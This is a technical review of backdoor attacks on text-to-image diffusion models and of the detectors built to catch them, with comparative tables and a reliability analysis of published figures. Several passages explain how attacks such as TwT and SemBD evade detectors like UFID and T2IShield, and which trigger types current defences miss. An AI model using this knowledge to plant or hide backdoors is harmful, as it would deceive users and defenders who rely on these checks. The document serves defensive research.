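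The detector's AUROC was at least 97% for six of the eight backdoors that Zhai and colleagues tested, including the version of Rickrolling that changes only the style. It was lower for a fixed sentence (89.7%, with 79.2% accuracy) and for EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" (85.5%, with 71.7% accuracy).

NaviT2I assumes that at least one token stands out. A trigger of several words can still meet this condition, because hiding any one of them usually disables the backdoor and sharply changes the network's activity. The same could be true of a pair such as "doctor" and "reading", if the prompt contains enough other words for comparison.

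The method is less suited to a trigger that is a sentence structure, because the structure may depend on almost every word. If hiding any of the five words in the example disabled the backdoor, the values might be 5.0, 5.5, 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0. The score would be 7.0 / 5.5, or about 1.3, the same as for the harmless prompt. The values are five times as large as the harmless prompt's, but none stands out from the others. NaviT2I also skips very common words such as "the" and "when", which help to define a structure.

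Zhai and colleagues did not test a syntactic trigger, since image datasets contain few suitable sentences. Instead, they used BadT2I's method to make a writing style, Bible-like prose, the trigger. The backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time and activated on 16.3% of harmless prompts, so they had no working attack to test the detector on. They suspect that cross-attention is too simple for a denoising network to learn such features. This limit would not protect against TwT, which teaches the syntactic structure to the text encoder.

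### How the output responds when attention is scaled

SET, the method that Li and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* in April 2026, leaves the prompt unchanged and disturbs the attention calculation. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

R(λ) = softmax(λ QKᵀ / √d) V

With λ = 1, this is ordinary cross-attention. A small λ evens out the weights, and a large λ gives nearly all the weight to the word with the highest score. In the earlier example of "red cat sleeping", scores of 1, 2 and 0 gave "cat" 67% of the weight. With λ = 0.2, "cat" gets 40%, "red" 33% and "sleeping" 27%. With λ = 7, "cat" gets 99.9%.

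The detector works in four steps:

1. It runs the first five denoising steps normally and records the outputs of selected cross-attention layers.
2. It repeats those steps with λ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. It also scales the self-attention layers, through which different parts of the image influence one another, because this makes the effect easier to measure.
3. For every factor, layer and step, it computes the average squared difference between the scaled and normal outputs. Together, these numbers form a profile of how the prompt responds.
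4. A small neural network condenses the profile to a point z. The alarm sounds if z is too far from c, the centre of the points for harmless prompts.

The network and the permitted distance R both come from 1,000 harmless prompts. Training minimises

R² + (1/νN) Σᵢ max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − R²)

N is the number of harmless prompts, and ν controls how many of them may fall outside the boundary. The first term keeps the harmless region small, and the second penalises harmless prompts that fall outside it. SET flags a new prompt if its squared distance from c exceeds R². Depending on the attack, the model may respond more strongly or more weakly to triggered prompts than to harmless ones, and a distance test can catch either.

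Li and colleagues support SET with a theorem, but the case for the method depends on their experiments. The theorem states that when λ is close to 1, the average squared change in the output is approximately Γ(λ − 1)². If Γ differs between triggered and harmless prompts, the averages for the two groups must differ too. But they assume this difference and do not prove that a backdoor creates one. The theorem also applies only near λ = 1, whereas the detector uses factors from 0.2 to 20.

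SET's running times are not reported. Its one normal run and five scaled runs, at five steps each, total 30 denoising steps, more than half the number used to generate a 50-step image. NaviT2I needs less computation for short prompts, but the computation SET needs doesn't grow with the number of words.

SET's tests included TwT. The table gives the TwT results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, alongside averages over TwT, Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit.

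| Detector | AUROC on TwT | Accuracy on TwT | Average AUROC, five attacks | Average accuracy, five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | 40.9% | 40.1% | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 5.5% | 49.2% | 69.3% | 76.2% |
| Dynamic attention, simple version | 72.1% | 46.8% | 79.5% | 74.8% |
| Dynamic attention, full version | 78.3% | 48.6% | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| NaviT2I | 54.9% | 52.1% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
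| SET | 92.9% | 64.9% | 95.1% | 84.8% |

SET ranked TwT's triggered prompts above harmless ones 92.9% of the time, far more often than any other detector, but classified only 64.9% of the prompts correctly. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would classify about 85% correctly. SET's boundary, learned from harmless prompts alone, was evidently far from that threshold. The defender would need examples of triggered prompts to find it.

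The covariance detector's AUROC of 5.5% on TwT is far below the roughly 50% expected from chance, so it separated triggered from harmless prompts very well but had them the wrong way round. TwT's attention disguise apparently made triggered prompts look even more normal than harmless ones. A defender couldn't fix this by reversing the detector's output, because that would fail on Rickrolling, where the same detector scored 99.9%.

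SET's results also depend heavily on its settings. Its AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 harmless training prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. Measuring three denoising steps instead of five lowered it to 42.0%, and measuring seven lowered it to 68.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that extra harmless prompts can make the harmless region too broad, but that doesn't easily explain why adding 200 prompts pushed the AUROC below the 50% expected from guessing. They could see which settings worked because they had triggered prompts to test. A defender without triggered prompts can't check this and can't assume that the same settings suit another model.

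### How far a generation departs from the usual course

Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, learns how harmless generations normally proceed and measures how far a new one deviates. At each denoising step t, it summarises the model's state in a list of numbers, rₜ. Some describe the attention weights, including how concentrated they are and how much attention each token receives. Others describe the latent and the noise estimate, including their size, their mix of coarse and fine detail, and how quickly they change.

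A small network G then predicts how this summary will change by the next step:

r̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ + G(rₜ, t)

Li and colleagues train G only on generations from harmless prompts. The prediction error at each step is

Eₜ = ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖² / d

where d is the number of entries in the summary. NDDL divides part of the generation into short windows, averages the error within each one, and takes the highest average as the prompt's score, S. In the main tests, a window was five steps long.

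The threshold is μ + mσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for a separate set of harmless prompts, and m sets how strict the detector is. If μ is 0.20, σ is 0.05 and m is 2, the threshold is 0.30. Suppose the error is 0.1 in two windows and 0.6 in a third. S is then 0.6, so the detector flags the prompt. NDDL uses windows because the average over all 15 steps would be 0.27, which is below the threshold.

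This must work if the backdoor pushes the summary off its normal course by more than twice the predictor's maximum error. If that maximum is η and the backdoor shifts the summary by δ, the measured error is at most η for a harmless prompt and at least δ − η for a triggered one, so the two ranges can't overlap when δ > 2η. But this assumes that G is just as accurate for triggered generations, which were not in its training data. The calculation also doesn't determine how large δ will be for a particular backdoor.

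In the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that also included STEDF, NDDL's accuracy was 99.0% for BadT2I, 98.5% for EvilEdit, 98.2% for both MasqLoRA and Rickrolling, and 96.8% for STEBA. On SDXL, it exceeded 97% for all five attacks. Li and colleagues tested only Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoising network has a different design. NDDL's accuracy there fell to 91.2%, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I.

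NDDL needed more than one source of information to be accurate. In a test on BadT2I, it was 63.5% accurate with attention weights alone, 59.5% with the latent alone and 58.7% with the noise estimate alone. Accuracy rose to 89.8% with attention weights and the latent together, and to 99.0% with all three.

For NDDL, the middle steps of the generation, 16 to 30, were the most revealing, and the first 15 were the least. NaviT2I needs only the first step because it compares two versions of one prompt from identical noise, so even a small early effect is visible. NDDL compares a generation with the usual course for other prompts, and a backdoor may need time to push it noticeably off that course. Li and colleagues give no running times, but a detector that monitors the middle steps has to wait until about 30 of the 50 steps are complete. The defender must also train a predictor for each model.

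If triggered prompts are rare, most of the prompts flagged by a detector with 99% accuracy can be harmless. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and NDDL catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million prompts, it would catch 99 triggered ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A larger m reduces the false alarms but lets more triggered prompts through.

In principle, NDDL can detect a backdoor with any form of trigger, because it relies only on the backdoor making the generation unusual. This could fail for a backdoor in the text encoder. If a triggered prompt got exactly the same vectors as a genuine request for the target, an unaltered denoising network would draw the target normally, and δ would be zero. Rickrolling also alters only the encoder, but NDDL detected it well, so its triggered prompts must not get exactly the same vectors as genuine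 requests. The NDDL tests covered five attacks, but not TwT, which also disguises its attention maps.

### Results for structures and meanings

The tests cover some kinds of trigger much better than others.

| Detector | Denoising steps before a verdict | Triggers in its own paper | Other triggers in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 50 | Characters and words | Fixed phrases and sentences, a sentence structure, a scene |
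| NaviT2I | About 7 for a short caption | Characters, words, phrases and one fixed sentence | A sentence structure, a scene |
| SET | About 30 | Characters, words, phrases and a sentence structure | – |
| NDDL | About 30 if it stops after the middle steps | Characters, phrases and one fixed sentence | – |

None of these tests includes a trigger that is an emotion or a pair of words that can appear separately in the prompt. "Beautiful cat" and "cool car" consist of everyday words, but the tests used them as fixed phrases.

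The evidence on scenes comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested T2IShield and NaviT2I on SemBD. They ran the test with their usual target, which contained several related things, and again with a single object. The second column gives the share of prompts that each detector flagged on a clean model.

| Detector | Clean model | SemBD, several things in the target | SemBD, one object in the target |
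|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | 11.4% | 25.8% | 100% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 5.4% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 12.0% | 34.0% |

Both tests used a meaning as the trigger, but T2IShield caught nearly every triggered prompt when the target was a single object. Its failure in the other test was therefore mostly due to the more complicated target. A trigger without a fixed token can still leave the trace that T2IShield measures, as TwT's did before Zhang and colleagues disguised its attention maps.

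The norm detector caught every triggered prompt in the single-object test, but it also flagged many harmless ones. Its accuracy was 80.4%, and all its errors were false alarms. If half the prompts were harmless, it flagged about 39% of them.

NaviT2I caught only a third of the triggered prompts even with a single object, as would be expected if the scene's influence is spread over several words and none of them stands out. Papers disagree about how well NaviT2I detects TwT, and a high detection rate can be misleading. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, it flagged 76.8% of TwT's triggered prompts but had an overall accuracy of 46.3%, so it must also have flagged more than half of the harmless ones. TwT had badly damaged the encoder in their experiments, so harmless prompts may have looked abnormal too.

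### Locating the trigger

After a detector flags a prompt, T2IShield can search for the part that contains the trigger. It splits the prompt in half, generates an image from each half, and compares both with the image from the full prompt. If one half still gives a very similar image, that half presumably contains the trigger, and T2IShield repeats the process on it until one token remains. The search takes about 39 seconds per prompt, and its best F1 score was 86.4%.

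NDDL replaces one word at a time with words that carry little meaning, such as "the", "some" and "with". Before using a replacement word, the defender checks on harmless prompts that it barely changes the score by itself. The importance of word i is then

Cᵢ = S(p) − median of S(p with word i replaced)

NDDL takes the median over the replacement words so that one odd combination doesn't decide the result. A large Cᵢ means the prompt looks much more normal without that word, and NDDL marks the word as part of the trigger if Cᵢ exceeds a second threshold. With ten words and nine replacements for each, this takes 90 further scores.

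Li and colleagues counted how often each method identified every trigger token correctly.

| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

Once a defender has located a trigger token, they can erase its effect. Wang and colleagues did this for 16 triggers with Refact, a method for editing what a text encoder associates with a word. They made each trigger equivalent to an empty prompt, and the average attack success rate fell from 97% to 1%. The method suits triggers that are meaningless characters, but not words that people need in prompts, such as "reading".

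All the triggers in these tests consist of particular tokens, so the method has a correct answer to find. When the trigger is a sentence structure, the answer depends on the replacement word. In the invented prompt "When the rain stopped, the children ran outside", replacing "rain" with "some" breaks the grammar and should switch the backdoor off, so the method would mark "rain" as part of the trigger. Replacing it with "storm" keeps the grammar, so the backdoor should stay on and "rain" would appear irrelevant. The same is true of "children" and "ran". With low-meaning replacements, the method could mark nearly every word, although the trigger doesn't consist of particular words.

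T2IShield's search has a worse problem, because it can lead the defender to discard a correct detection. The search tests each half of the prompt separately, and neither "When the rain stopped" nor "the children ran outside" has the complete structure, so neither should produce the target. The search then classifies the prompt as a false alarm. The same can happen with a word pair if "doctor" falls in one half and "reading" in the other.

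When the trigger is a meaning, a replacement test can show which elements of that meaning are necessary, but not which words. In SemBD's scene of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, removing any one element usually switched the backdoor off on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the test might mark "cat", "chased", "butterfly" and "yard". But "kitten" works as well as "cat". If a prompt expresses an element twice, as in "a cat, a playful little kitten", replacing either word alone may leave the backdoor on, and the test would then mark neither.

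A defender can still learn from the pattern of results, especially by comparing different kinds of edit. The table shows the results we would expect based on the published attacks, although none of the four detectors makes this comparison.

| Trigger | One word replaced with "the" or "some" | One word replaced with a related word | Same meaning in a different sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
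| Fixed word | Off only for the trigger word | Off only for the trigger word | On if the word remains |
| Word pair | Usually off for either of the two words | Often on | On if both words remain |
| Sentence structure | Off for most words | Usually on | Off |
| Meaning | Usually off for words that express a necessary element | Usually on | On |

The last two columns are the most useful for triggers without a fixed token. If the target still appears when the words change but disappears when the sentence structure changes, the trigger is probably the structure. If it still appears after both changes, the trigger is more likely to be a meaning.

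The defender needs several images for each edit, because these backdoors can still fire when part of the trigger is missing. On SDXL, SemBD often produced the target even when the prompt left out the cat, so one image could easily suggest that the trigger didn't need the cat. For a bias such as the dark-skinned doctor, only a change in how often it appears is informative. The detector's score can replace the images only if it responds to the backdoor, and nobody has shown that NDDL's score does so when the trigger is a structure or a meaning.

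## Screening with only prompts and images

People who use a generator through a website or a paid service can only send prompts and look at the images. UFID and BlackMirror are detectors designed for this black-box setting. Textual perturbation instead changes every prompt before generation, with no detection step, to try to break any trigger it contains.

### How alike the images are

UFID tests whether the picture stays much the same when the prompt changes. Guan and colleagues, who presented it at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, describe four steps:

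1. The defender makes four copies of the prompt and adds a different unrelated phrase to the end of each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
2. The generator draws one image for the original prompt and one for each copy.
3. An image encoder, usually CLIP, turns each image into a vector.
4. The defender computes the cosine between every pair of vectors and combines the results into one score, which is the average apart from a constant factor. UFID flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

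Suppose UFID compares five images, which make ten pairs, and its threshold is an average similarity of 0.85. It passes a harmless prompt whose images average 0.75, but flags a trigger that produces nearly the same cat every time, with an average of 0.94.

Guan and colleagues set the threshold using 20 clean prompts and no triggered ones. They generate an image for each prompt, calculate its average similarity to the other 19 images, and use the highest of these averages as the threshold. But the 20 prompts describe different things, whereas UFID's five images all come from versions of one prompt. Images from harmless versions of a prompt could therefore be similar enough to exceed the threshold because they share a subject.

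In the original tests, UFID's AUROC was 94% to 96% for VillanDiffusion and about 90% for Rickrolling when the target replaced the whole image. It fell to 87% when Rickrolling changed only the style, and to about 82% for the personalization attack.

Guan and colleagues also argue mathematically that triggered images vary less than clean ones after a small change to the input. Their proof covers adding noise to the input of a generator that takes no text, and it assumes that clean images are more varied. It therefore can't show that appending phrases to a prompt will expose a backdoor.

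The assumption fails for BadT2I. In one version, its trigger makes the model draw a bike instead of a motorbike, but the street, the rider and the weather still follow the prompt. UFID's scores for triggered and clean prompts were almost indistinguishable. Guan and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the CLIP similarity between the prompt and its image, so that a poor match makes a prompt more suspicious. With both measures, AUROC was 94% when BadT2I swapped an object, 90% when it added a patch and 86% when it changed the style.

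Measurements in *BlackMirror* make these results surprising. On BadT2I, the average similarity between images was 0.748 for harmless prompts and 0.757 to 0.767 for triggered ones. The match between prompt and image was 0.321 for harmless prompts, 0.305 when the backdoor replaced a dog with a cat, and about 0.320 when it added a patch or changed the style. Neither measure separates harmless from triggered prompts well, although the paper didn't test the two measures together.

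### When the trigger breaks and when it holds

UFID works only if altered copies of the prompt still produce the target. When the trigger is a sentence structure, appending a phrase can deactivate the backdoor, so that only the original prompt produces the target.

Suppose the four normal pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.5 to the target picture. Six pairs score 0.8 and four score 0.5, for an average of 0.68. A harmless prompt with five normal pictures would average 0.8. Because UFID flags only high similarity, the triggered prompt looks less suspicious than the harmless one, despite the odd picture.

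An experiment in *Trigger without Trace* shows how much TwT's evasion of UFID depends on this sensitivity to wording. When Zhang and colleagues left the harmless near matches out of TwT's training, UFID flagged 100% of triggered prompts. When they included them, UFID flagged 14.5%, or 0.75% in the paper's main test. UFID can therefore detect a syntactic trigger, but training on near matches, which stops the backdoor from firing by accident, also hides it from UFID.

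A semantic trigger may evade UFID in another way. Appending "Iron Man" to a sentence about a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard leaves the whole scene in the prompt, so SemBD's backdoor should stay active. But its target is a description rather than a fixed picture, such as an astronaut on a horse on Mars, which the model can draw from many angles. Each appended phrase may also add something different, so the images could vary as much as those from a harmless prompt.

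Chen and colleagues found that UFID flagged 20.05% of SemBD's triggered prompts, compared with 18.65% of prompts on a clean model. Across six random seeds, the rate for triggered prompts ranged from 15.0% to 21.6%. On a test set with equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, UFID classified 39.5% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

T2IShield did better when the target was a single object, but UFID did not, flagging only 15.7% of triggered prompts. Perhaps pictures of one object already vary enough to avoid being flagged, or the appended phrases sometimes switch the backdoor off. Counting how often the target appeared in the altered copies would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this count.

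### Changing the prompt before generation

*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* describes textual perturbation as a filter between the user and the generator. The filter first replaces look-alike characters with ordinary Latin ones, then swaps some words for synonyms or translations ("white cat" becomes "white gato"), and finally makes small random spelling changes ("beautiful car" becomes "beautful car"). The generator then draws a single image from the altered prompt. This takes much less computation than generating five, but the user never learns whether the prompt contained a trigger.

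In the original tests, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for Rickrolling and for textual inversion, which personalizes a model by changing one token's vector. VillanDiffusion still succeeded 28% of the time with one trigger and 30% with another.

The researchers explain the successes by examining the text encoder. Before an attack, "beautiful car" and "beautiful automobile" have similar vectors. Textual inversion moves the vector for "beautiful car" towards the target, a Chow Chow dog, but leaves "beautiful automobile" where it was. Replacing the trigger with a close neighbour therefore makes the model generate a car again.

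If this explanation is right, a syntactic trigger should break easily when someone moves, adds or removes a word, but a semantic trigger should survive any rewording that keeps the meaning, because neighbouring wordings also activate the backdoor.

The only direct test on either kind was on TwT, which still succeeded 35.5% of the time. The defence mostly changed words without rearranging the sentence, so this result doesn't contradict the prediction.

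The evidence on whether altering a prompt disables semantic triggers is indirect. SemBD's success on unseen paraphrases suggests that substituting synonyms is unlikely to help much. Translation or misspelling might disable a semantic trigger if the encoder no longer captured the words' meaning, but then the generator couldn't follow the request either. A defender can delete a Cyrillic o or rearrange a sentence without changing what the user asked for, but removing a semantic trigger changes the request itself.

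The effect on harmless prompts depends on the measure. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* reports that FID improved in every test, for example from 41.36 to 31.25 for Rickrolling, and concludes that the loss of meaning was acceptable. But FID doesn't compare images with their prompts, so realistic pictures of the wrong thing can still score well.

*Trigger without Trace* found that images matched the original prompts far less closely after the prompts were changed. The CLIP score fell sharply, and a similar measure from another model, BLIP, dropped from 60.84 to 3.26. Zhang and colleagues used a harsh setting, in which any word could be replaced and the prompt went through three kinds of change in turn. A gentler setting would do less harm but might leave more triggers intact. Neither paper measures this trade-off across a range of settings.

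### Comparing the image with the request

BlackMirror, published in March 2026, doesn't require the whole image to stay the same. It searches for a difference between the prompt and the picture, then tests whether that difference persists. For objects, it works as follows:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the image five times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least three of the lists.
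2. The language model compares the two lists. Objects in both are "safe". Objects only in the image are "new", and objects only in the prompt are "lost".
3. BlackMirror randomly removes safe objects from the prompt to make variants, then generates five more images.
4. For each new or lost object, the vision-language model judges whether it appears in each of the five images. BlackMirror flags the prompt if a new object is consistently present or a lost one is consistently absent.

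The last step uses probabilities. If pᵢ(o) is the model's probability that object o appears in image i, the scores are

s_new(o) = average of pᵢ(o)

s_lost(o) = average of (1 − pᵢ(o))

BlackMirror takes the highest score among all the suspicious objects and compares it with a threshold of 0.999.

Suppose the prompt is "a dog under an umbrella" and the image shows a cat under an umbrella beside a tree. The umbrella is safe, the cat and the tree are new, and the dog is lost. BlackMirror removes the umbrella and generates five images. If the tree appears in only two of them, its score is about 0.4. If the cat clearly appears in all five, its score can exceed 0.999. The threshold is so strict that four probabilities of 1 and one of 0.99, which average 0.998, fall below it.

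Two other checks run in parallel, one for an unrequested style and one for a region that looks pasted in. An alarm from any of the three checks flags the prompt.

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows detection rates and false alarm rates for UFID and BlackMirror on the same attacks.

| Attack and target | UFID, detected | UFID, false alarms | BlackMirror, detected | BlackMirror, false alarms |
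|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, dog becomes cat | 76.0% | 52.0% | 90.0% | 14.3% |
| EvilEdit, cat becomes zebra | 66.7% | 37.9% | 85.7% | 10.3% |
| Personalization, dog becomes cat | 73.9% | 51.9% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Rickrolling, dog becomes cat | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| VillanDiffusion, one fixed image | 83.3% | 0% | 100% | 28.1% |
| BadT2I, added patch | 84.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 64.5% | 68.4% | 100% | 20.0% |
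| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 88.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% | 28.0% |
| Average | 79.6% | 48.8% | 95.4% | 15.1% |

BlackMirror did better than UFID on every attack except VillanDiffusion, whose fixed target image is what UFID is designed to detect. BlackMirror's average F1 score was 89.5%, compared with 72.3% for UFID and 87.1% for NaviT2I, which needs access to the model's internals. A BlackMirror check took about 25 seconds, slightly longer than a UFID check.

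False alarms are still a problem. The paper's text reports a rate below 5% for object swaps, but its table shows 14.3% for one swap and 10.3% for another. At the average rate, about one harmless prompt in seven would raise an alarm. Without the test for persistence, the average false alarm rate was 93.1%, because pictures nearly always contain something the prompt didn't mention.

In a second set of tests with other targets, BlackMirror's average detection rate was 90.1%, with 11.0% false alarms. But it caught only 52% of triggered prompts when BadT2I replaced a motorbike with a bike. One likely reason is that the rule for comparing the lists accepts a "typical visual instance" of what the user requested, and a bike may count as close enough to a motorbike.

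*BlackMirror* takes most of its attack settings from *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models. These settings cover several kinds of target, but every trigger is a fixed character, word or phrase. The experiments therefore show that the method handles varied targets, but do not test it on triggers that aren't fixed text.

BlackMirror's design suggests how it might perform on other triggers. If SemBD turns a cat chasing a butterfly into an astronaut on Mars, none of the requested objects is safe, so BlackMirror has nothing to remove from the prompt. The trigger stays intact, the astronaut should keep appearing, and BlackMirror should flag the prompt. The same applies to TwT when its target shares nothing with the request. But one of TwT's test targets includes a woman. If the prompt also mentions a woman, BlackMirror may remove her as a safe object, break the sentence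 structure that acts as the trigger, and classify a real backdoor as a chance difference.

### Features the prompt leaves open

Removing safe objects from the prompt is a greater problem when the trigger is a pair of words. BlackMirror treats correctly drawn objects as unrelated to the trigger. In the attack by Naseh and colleagues, the model draws the doctor correctly, but "doctor" is half of the trigger, so removing it from the prompt can switch off the bias that BlackMirror is meant to verify.

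Many of these biases would not reach that stage. BlackMirror's object lists include things such as people and books, but not a person's age, skin colour or mood, so an old doctor and a young one are both listed as a doctor. The style check covers artistic style, which doesn't include a sad expression. A logo printed on a shirt doesn't have to look pasted in.

An added object, such as Einstein's top hat, could appear in the list of new objects. But that backdoor produced the hat in only 47.4% of images. If each image had that chance independently, all five would show the hat only about 2.4% of the time, so BlackMirror would usually filter out the hat, even if every variant kept both trigger words. A lower threshold would catch more of these biases but also flag more of the ordinary objects that models tend to add.

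The main obstacle is that a prompt for a doctor doesn't specify skin colour, so no single image can contradict it on that point. Better object recognition wouldn't help. The attack changes how often a feature appears, so detecting it requires many images and something to compare them with.

Suppose the model has the backdoor that makes doctors dark-skinned when the prompt contains both "doctor" and "reading". The prompt "a doctor reading a book" then illustrates what each of the three methods would measure. The scores in this example are invented, and the papers on the methods don't test this backdoor.

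UFID would append its four phrases and compare five images of doctors with books. Their average similarity might be 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the same prompts on a clean model, because both models draw a doctor and a book each time and skin colour is only a small part of what the image vectors represent. With a threshold of 0.85, UFID would let the prompt through, and a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag it on the clean model.

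Textual perturbation might change the prompt to "a physician reading a boook". The bias would probably remain, since "physician" also activates this backdoor. The method takes no measurements, so the user would receive one plausible picture and could not tell whether the change had any effect.

BlackMirror would list "doctor" and "book" for the prompt, and perhaps "man in a white coat", "book" and "bookshelf" for the image. It would match the man to the doctor, leaving only the bookshelf as new. It would then remove the book or the doctor from the prompt and measure how consistently the bookshelf still appeared. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.10 would average 0.64, so the prompt would pass without any question about the doctor's skin colour.

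A user who suspected this bias could find it by counting images. At the rates Naseh and colleagues measured, about 81 of 100 images from prompts with both words would show a dark-skinned doctor, compared with about 33 of 100 from prompts with only one. Such a gap would not prove tampering, since their clean model also generated images of old people more often for "Chinese" and "eating" together than for one of those words alone.

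Counting also requires the user to know which words and which feature to examine. Researchers on bias removal have started to include such attacks in their tests. *AutoDebias* (2025) tests an automated debiasing framework on 17 models with biases planted using the method by Naseh and colleagues. The biases cover demographic traits and details such as Nike T-shirts. A black-box user running this kind of search would need a service that allows thousands of test images.

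## How far the published success and evasion figures can be trusted

A claim that an attack "evades detection" is usually based on one team's tests of three or four detectors on a single model. Its reliability depends on whether another team got similar results, what actually hid the attack, how many harmless prompts the detectors flagged, and whether the tests covered the relevant kind of model and trigger.

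### When another team runs the attack

Zhang and colleagues compared TwT, their syntactic attack, with four fixed-token attacks. Chen and colleagues later tested all five alongside SemBD. The table shows FID as the change from the clean model, because the clean models scored 19.08 in one study and 24.49 in the other. Sample size probably explains part of that difference, because smaller samples raise FID, and Chen and colleagues used 5,000 captions while Zhang and colleagues used about 30,000.

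| Attack | Success, Zhang and colleagues | Success, Chen and colleagues | FID change, Zhang and colleagues | FID change, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 97.25% | 97.56% | +52.97 | +0.32 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.50% | 90.80% | +1.25 | −0.01 |
| EvilEdit | 75.75% | 100% | +0.03 | −0.28 |
| BadT2I | 65.50% | 53.60% | −0.74 | −0.06 |
| TwT | 97.50% | 66.20% | +1.74 | +24.21 |

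Rickrolling's success rate is almost identical in the two studies, but TwT's is 31 points lower in the second study and EvilEdit's is 24 points higher.

In each study, the attack that ruined image quality was one that another team had invented. Rickrolling badly damaged the model in Zhang and colleagues' tests but not in Chen and colleagues', and the reverse happened with TwT. The most likely reason is tuning, since a team that compares seven attacks is unlikely to adjust its rivals' as carefully as its own. When Zhang and colleagues varied TwT's training settings, FID reached 50.97 in one variant and 59.8 in another, similar to the 48.70 that Chen and colleagues measured for it.

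The choice of test sentences may also have improved TwT's results in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues took the test and training sentences from the same machine-written batch, so the test sentences probably resembled the training sentences more than prompts written by other people would.

Even 66.2% may overstate how well TwT worked in the second study. The average CLIP score between its triggered images and the target was 13.36, not far above the 9.63 that Chen and colleagues list for a clean model. SemBD scored 28.16. If two thirds of TwT's images had clearly shown the target, the average should have been higher, unless the images were badly degraded.

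The developers' figure is still the safer one to use when estimating the threat, because a real attacker can keep adjusting a model before releasing it. The second figure better indicates how easily others can reproduce the attack.

A low success rate can also make an attack look stealthier than it is. Detection rates count every prompt that contains the trigger, even if the backdoor failed and the model drew a normal picture. In Chen and colleagues' tests, BadT2I worked on 53.6% of triggered prompts, and UFID flagged 46.5% of them. If the backdoor worked on every prompt UFID flagged, UFID caught 87% of the successful attacks. The true share is probably lower, since UFID also flags many harmless prompts, but it could still be well above 46.5%.

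### One detector, three verdicts

Both studies also ran three of the same detectors. Each cell in the next table gives the share of triggered prompts the detector flagged, first in Zhang and colleagues' run and then in Chen and colleagues'. The first row shows how many prompts the detectors flagged on a clean model.

| Attack | T2IShield, norm | T2IShield, covariance | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 9.64% / 11.41% | 6.34% / 5.39% | 15.42% / 18.65% |
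| Rickrolling | 88.75% / 83.67% | 78.75% / 69.85% | 64.25% / 67.50% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.75% / 96.70% | 93.75% / 68.51% | 86.25% / 85.76% |
| EvilEdit | 4.00% / 35.20% | 1.00% / 10.80% | 4.00% / 37.00% |
| BadT2I | 10.00% / 13.60% | 6.00% / 7.40% | 40.50% / 46.50% |
| TwT | 3.00% / 4.00% | 0.50% / 0.20% | 0.75% / 25.70% |

Of the 15 pairs of results for attacks, 11 differ by less than ten percentage points, so the two teams probably ran the detectors in much the same way. But T2IShield's norm detector caught 4% of EvilEdit's triggered prompts in one study and 35.2% in the other. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap, because Zhang and colleagues used 400 triggered prompts, and a result of 4% in a sample that size is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2.5% to 6.4%.

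Li and colleagues, who developed NDDL, give a third verdict. They tested T2IShield on EvilEdit with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts and report an accuracy of 85.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy depends on the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f:

accuracy = (d + 1 − f) / 2

Even with no false alarms, a detector that catches 35.2% of triggered prompts can't exceed 67.6% accuracy, and one that catches 4% can't exceed 52%. To reach 85.3% accuracy, T2IShield must have caught at least 70.6% of triggered prompts, so the three results can't describe the same detector performing equally well against the same attack.

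Chen and colleagues also report accuracy on balanced data, so a reader can rearrange the formula to estimate the false alarm rate:

f = 1 + d − 2 × accuracy

The norm detector flagged 35.2% of triggered prompts on EvilEdit, and its accuracy of 55.5% implies that it also flagged about 24% of harmless ones, so it hardly separated the two groups. Zhang and colleagues' detector did no better, flagging fewer triggered prompts than prompts on a clean model. The first two studies therefore agree more than their detection rates suggest, since T2IShield nearly failed in both. *BackdoorDM*, the 2025 benchmark, supports them. It examined EvilEdit's attention maps and did not find the pattern that T2IShield relies on.

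These estimates assume that the detection rate and the accuracy come from the same test, which is not always true. Chen and colleagues report that NaviT2I detected 68.6% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts with an accuracy of 88.3%. The highest accuracy possible at that detection rate is 84.3%, so those two figures must come from different runs. The other estimates are best treated as approximate.

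The different versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.4 and 1.5, might explain part of the gap between the first two studies. They don't explain the third result, because Li and colleagues also used 1.5 and got similar accuracy on SDXL (83.5%).

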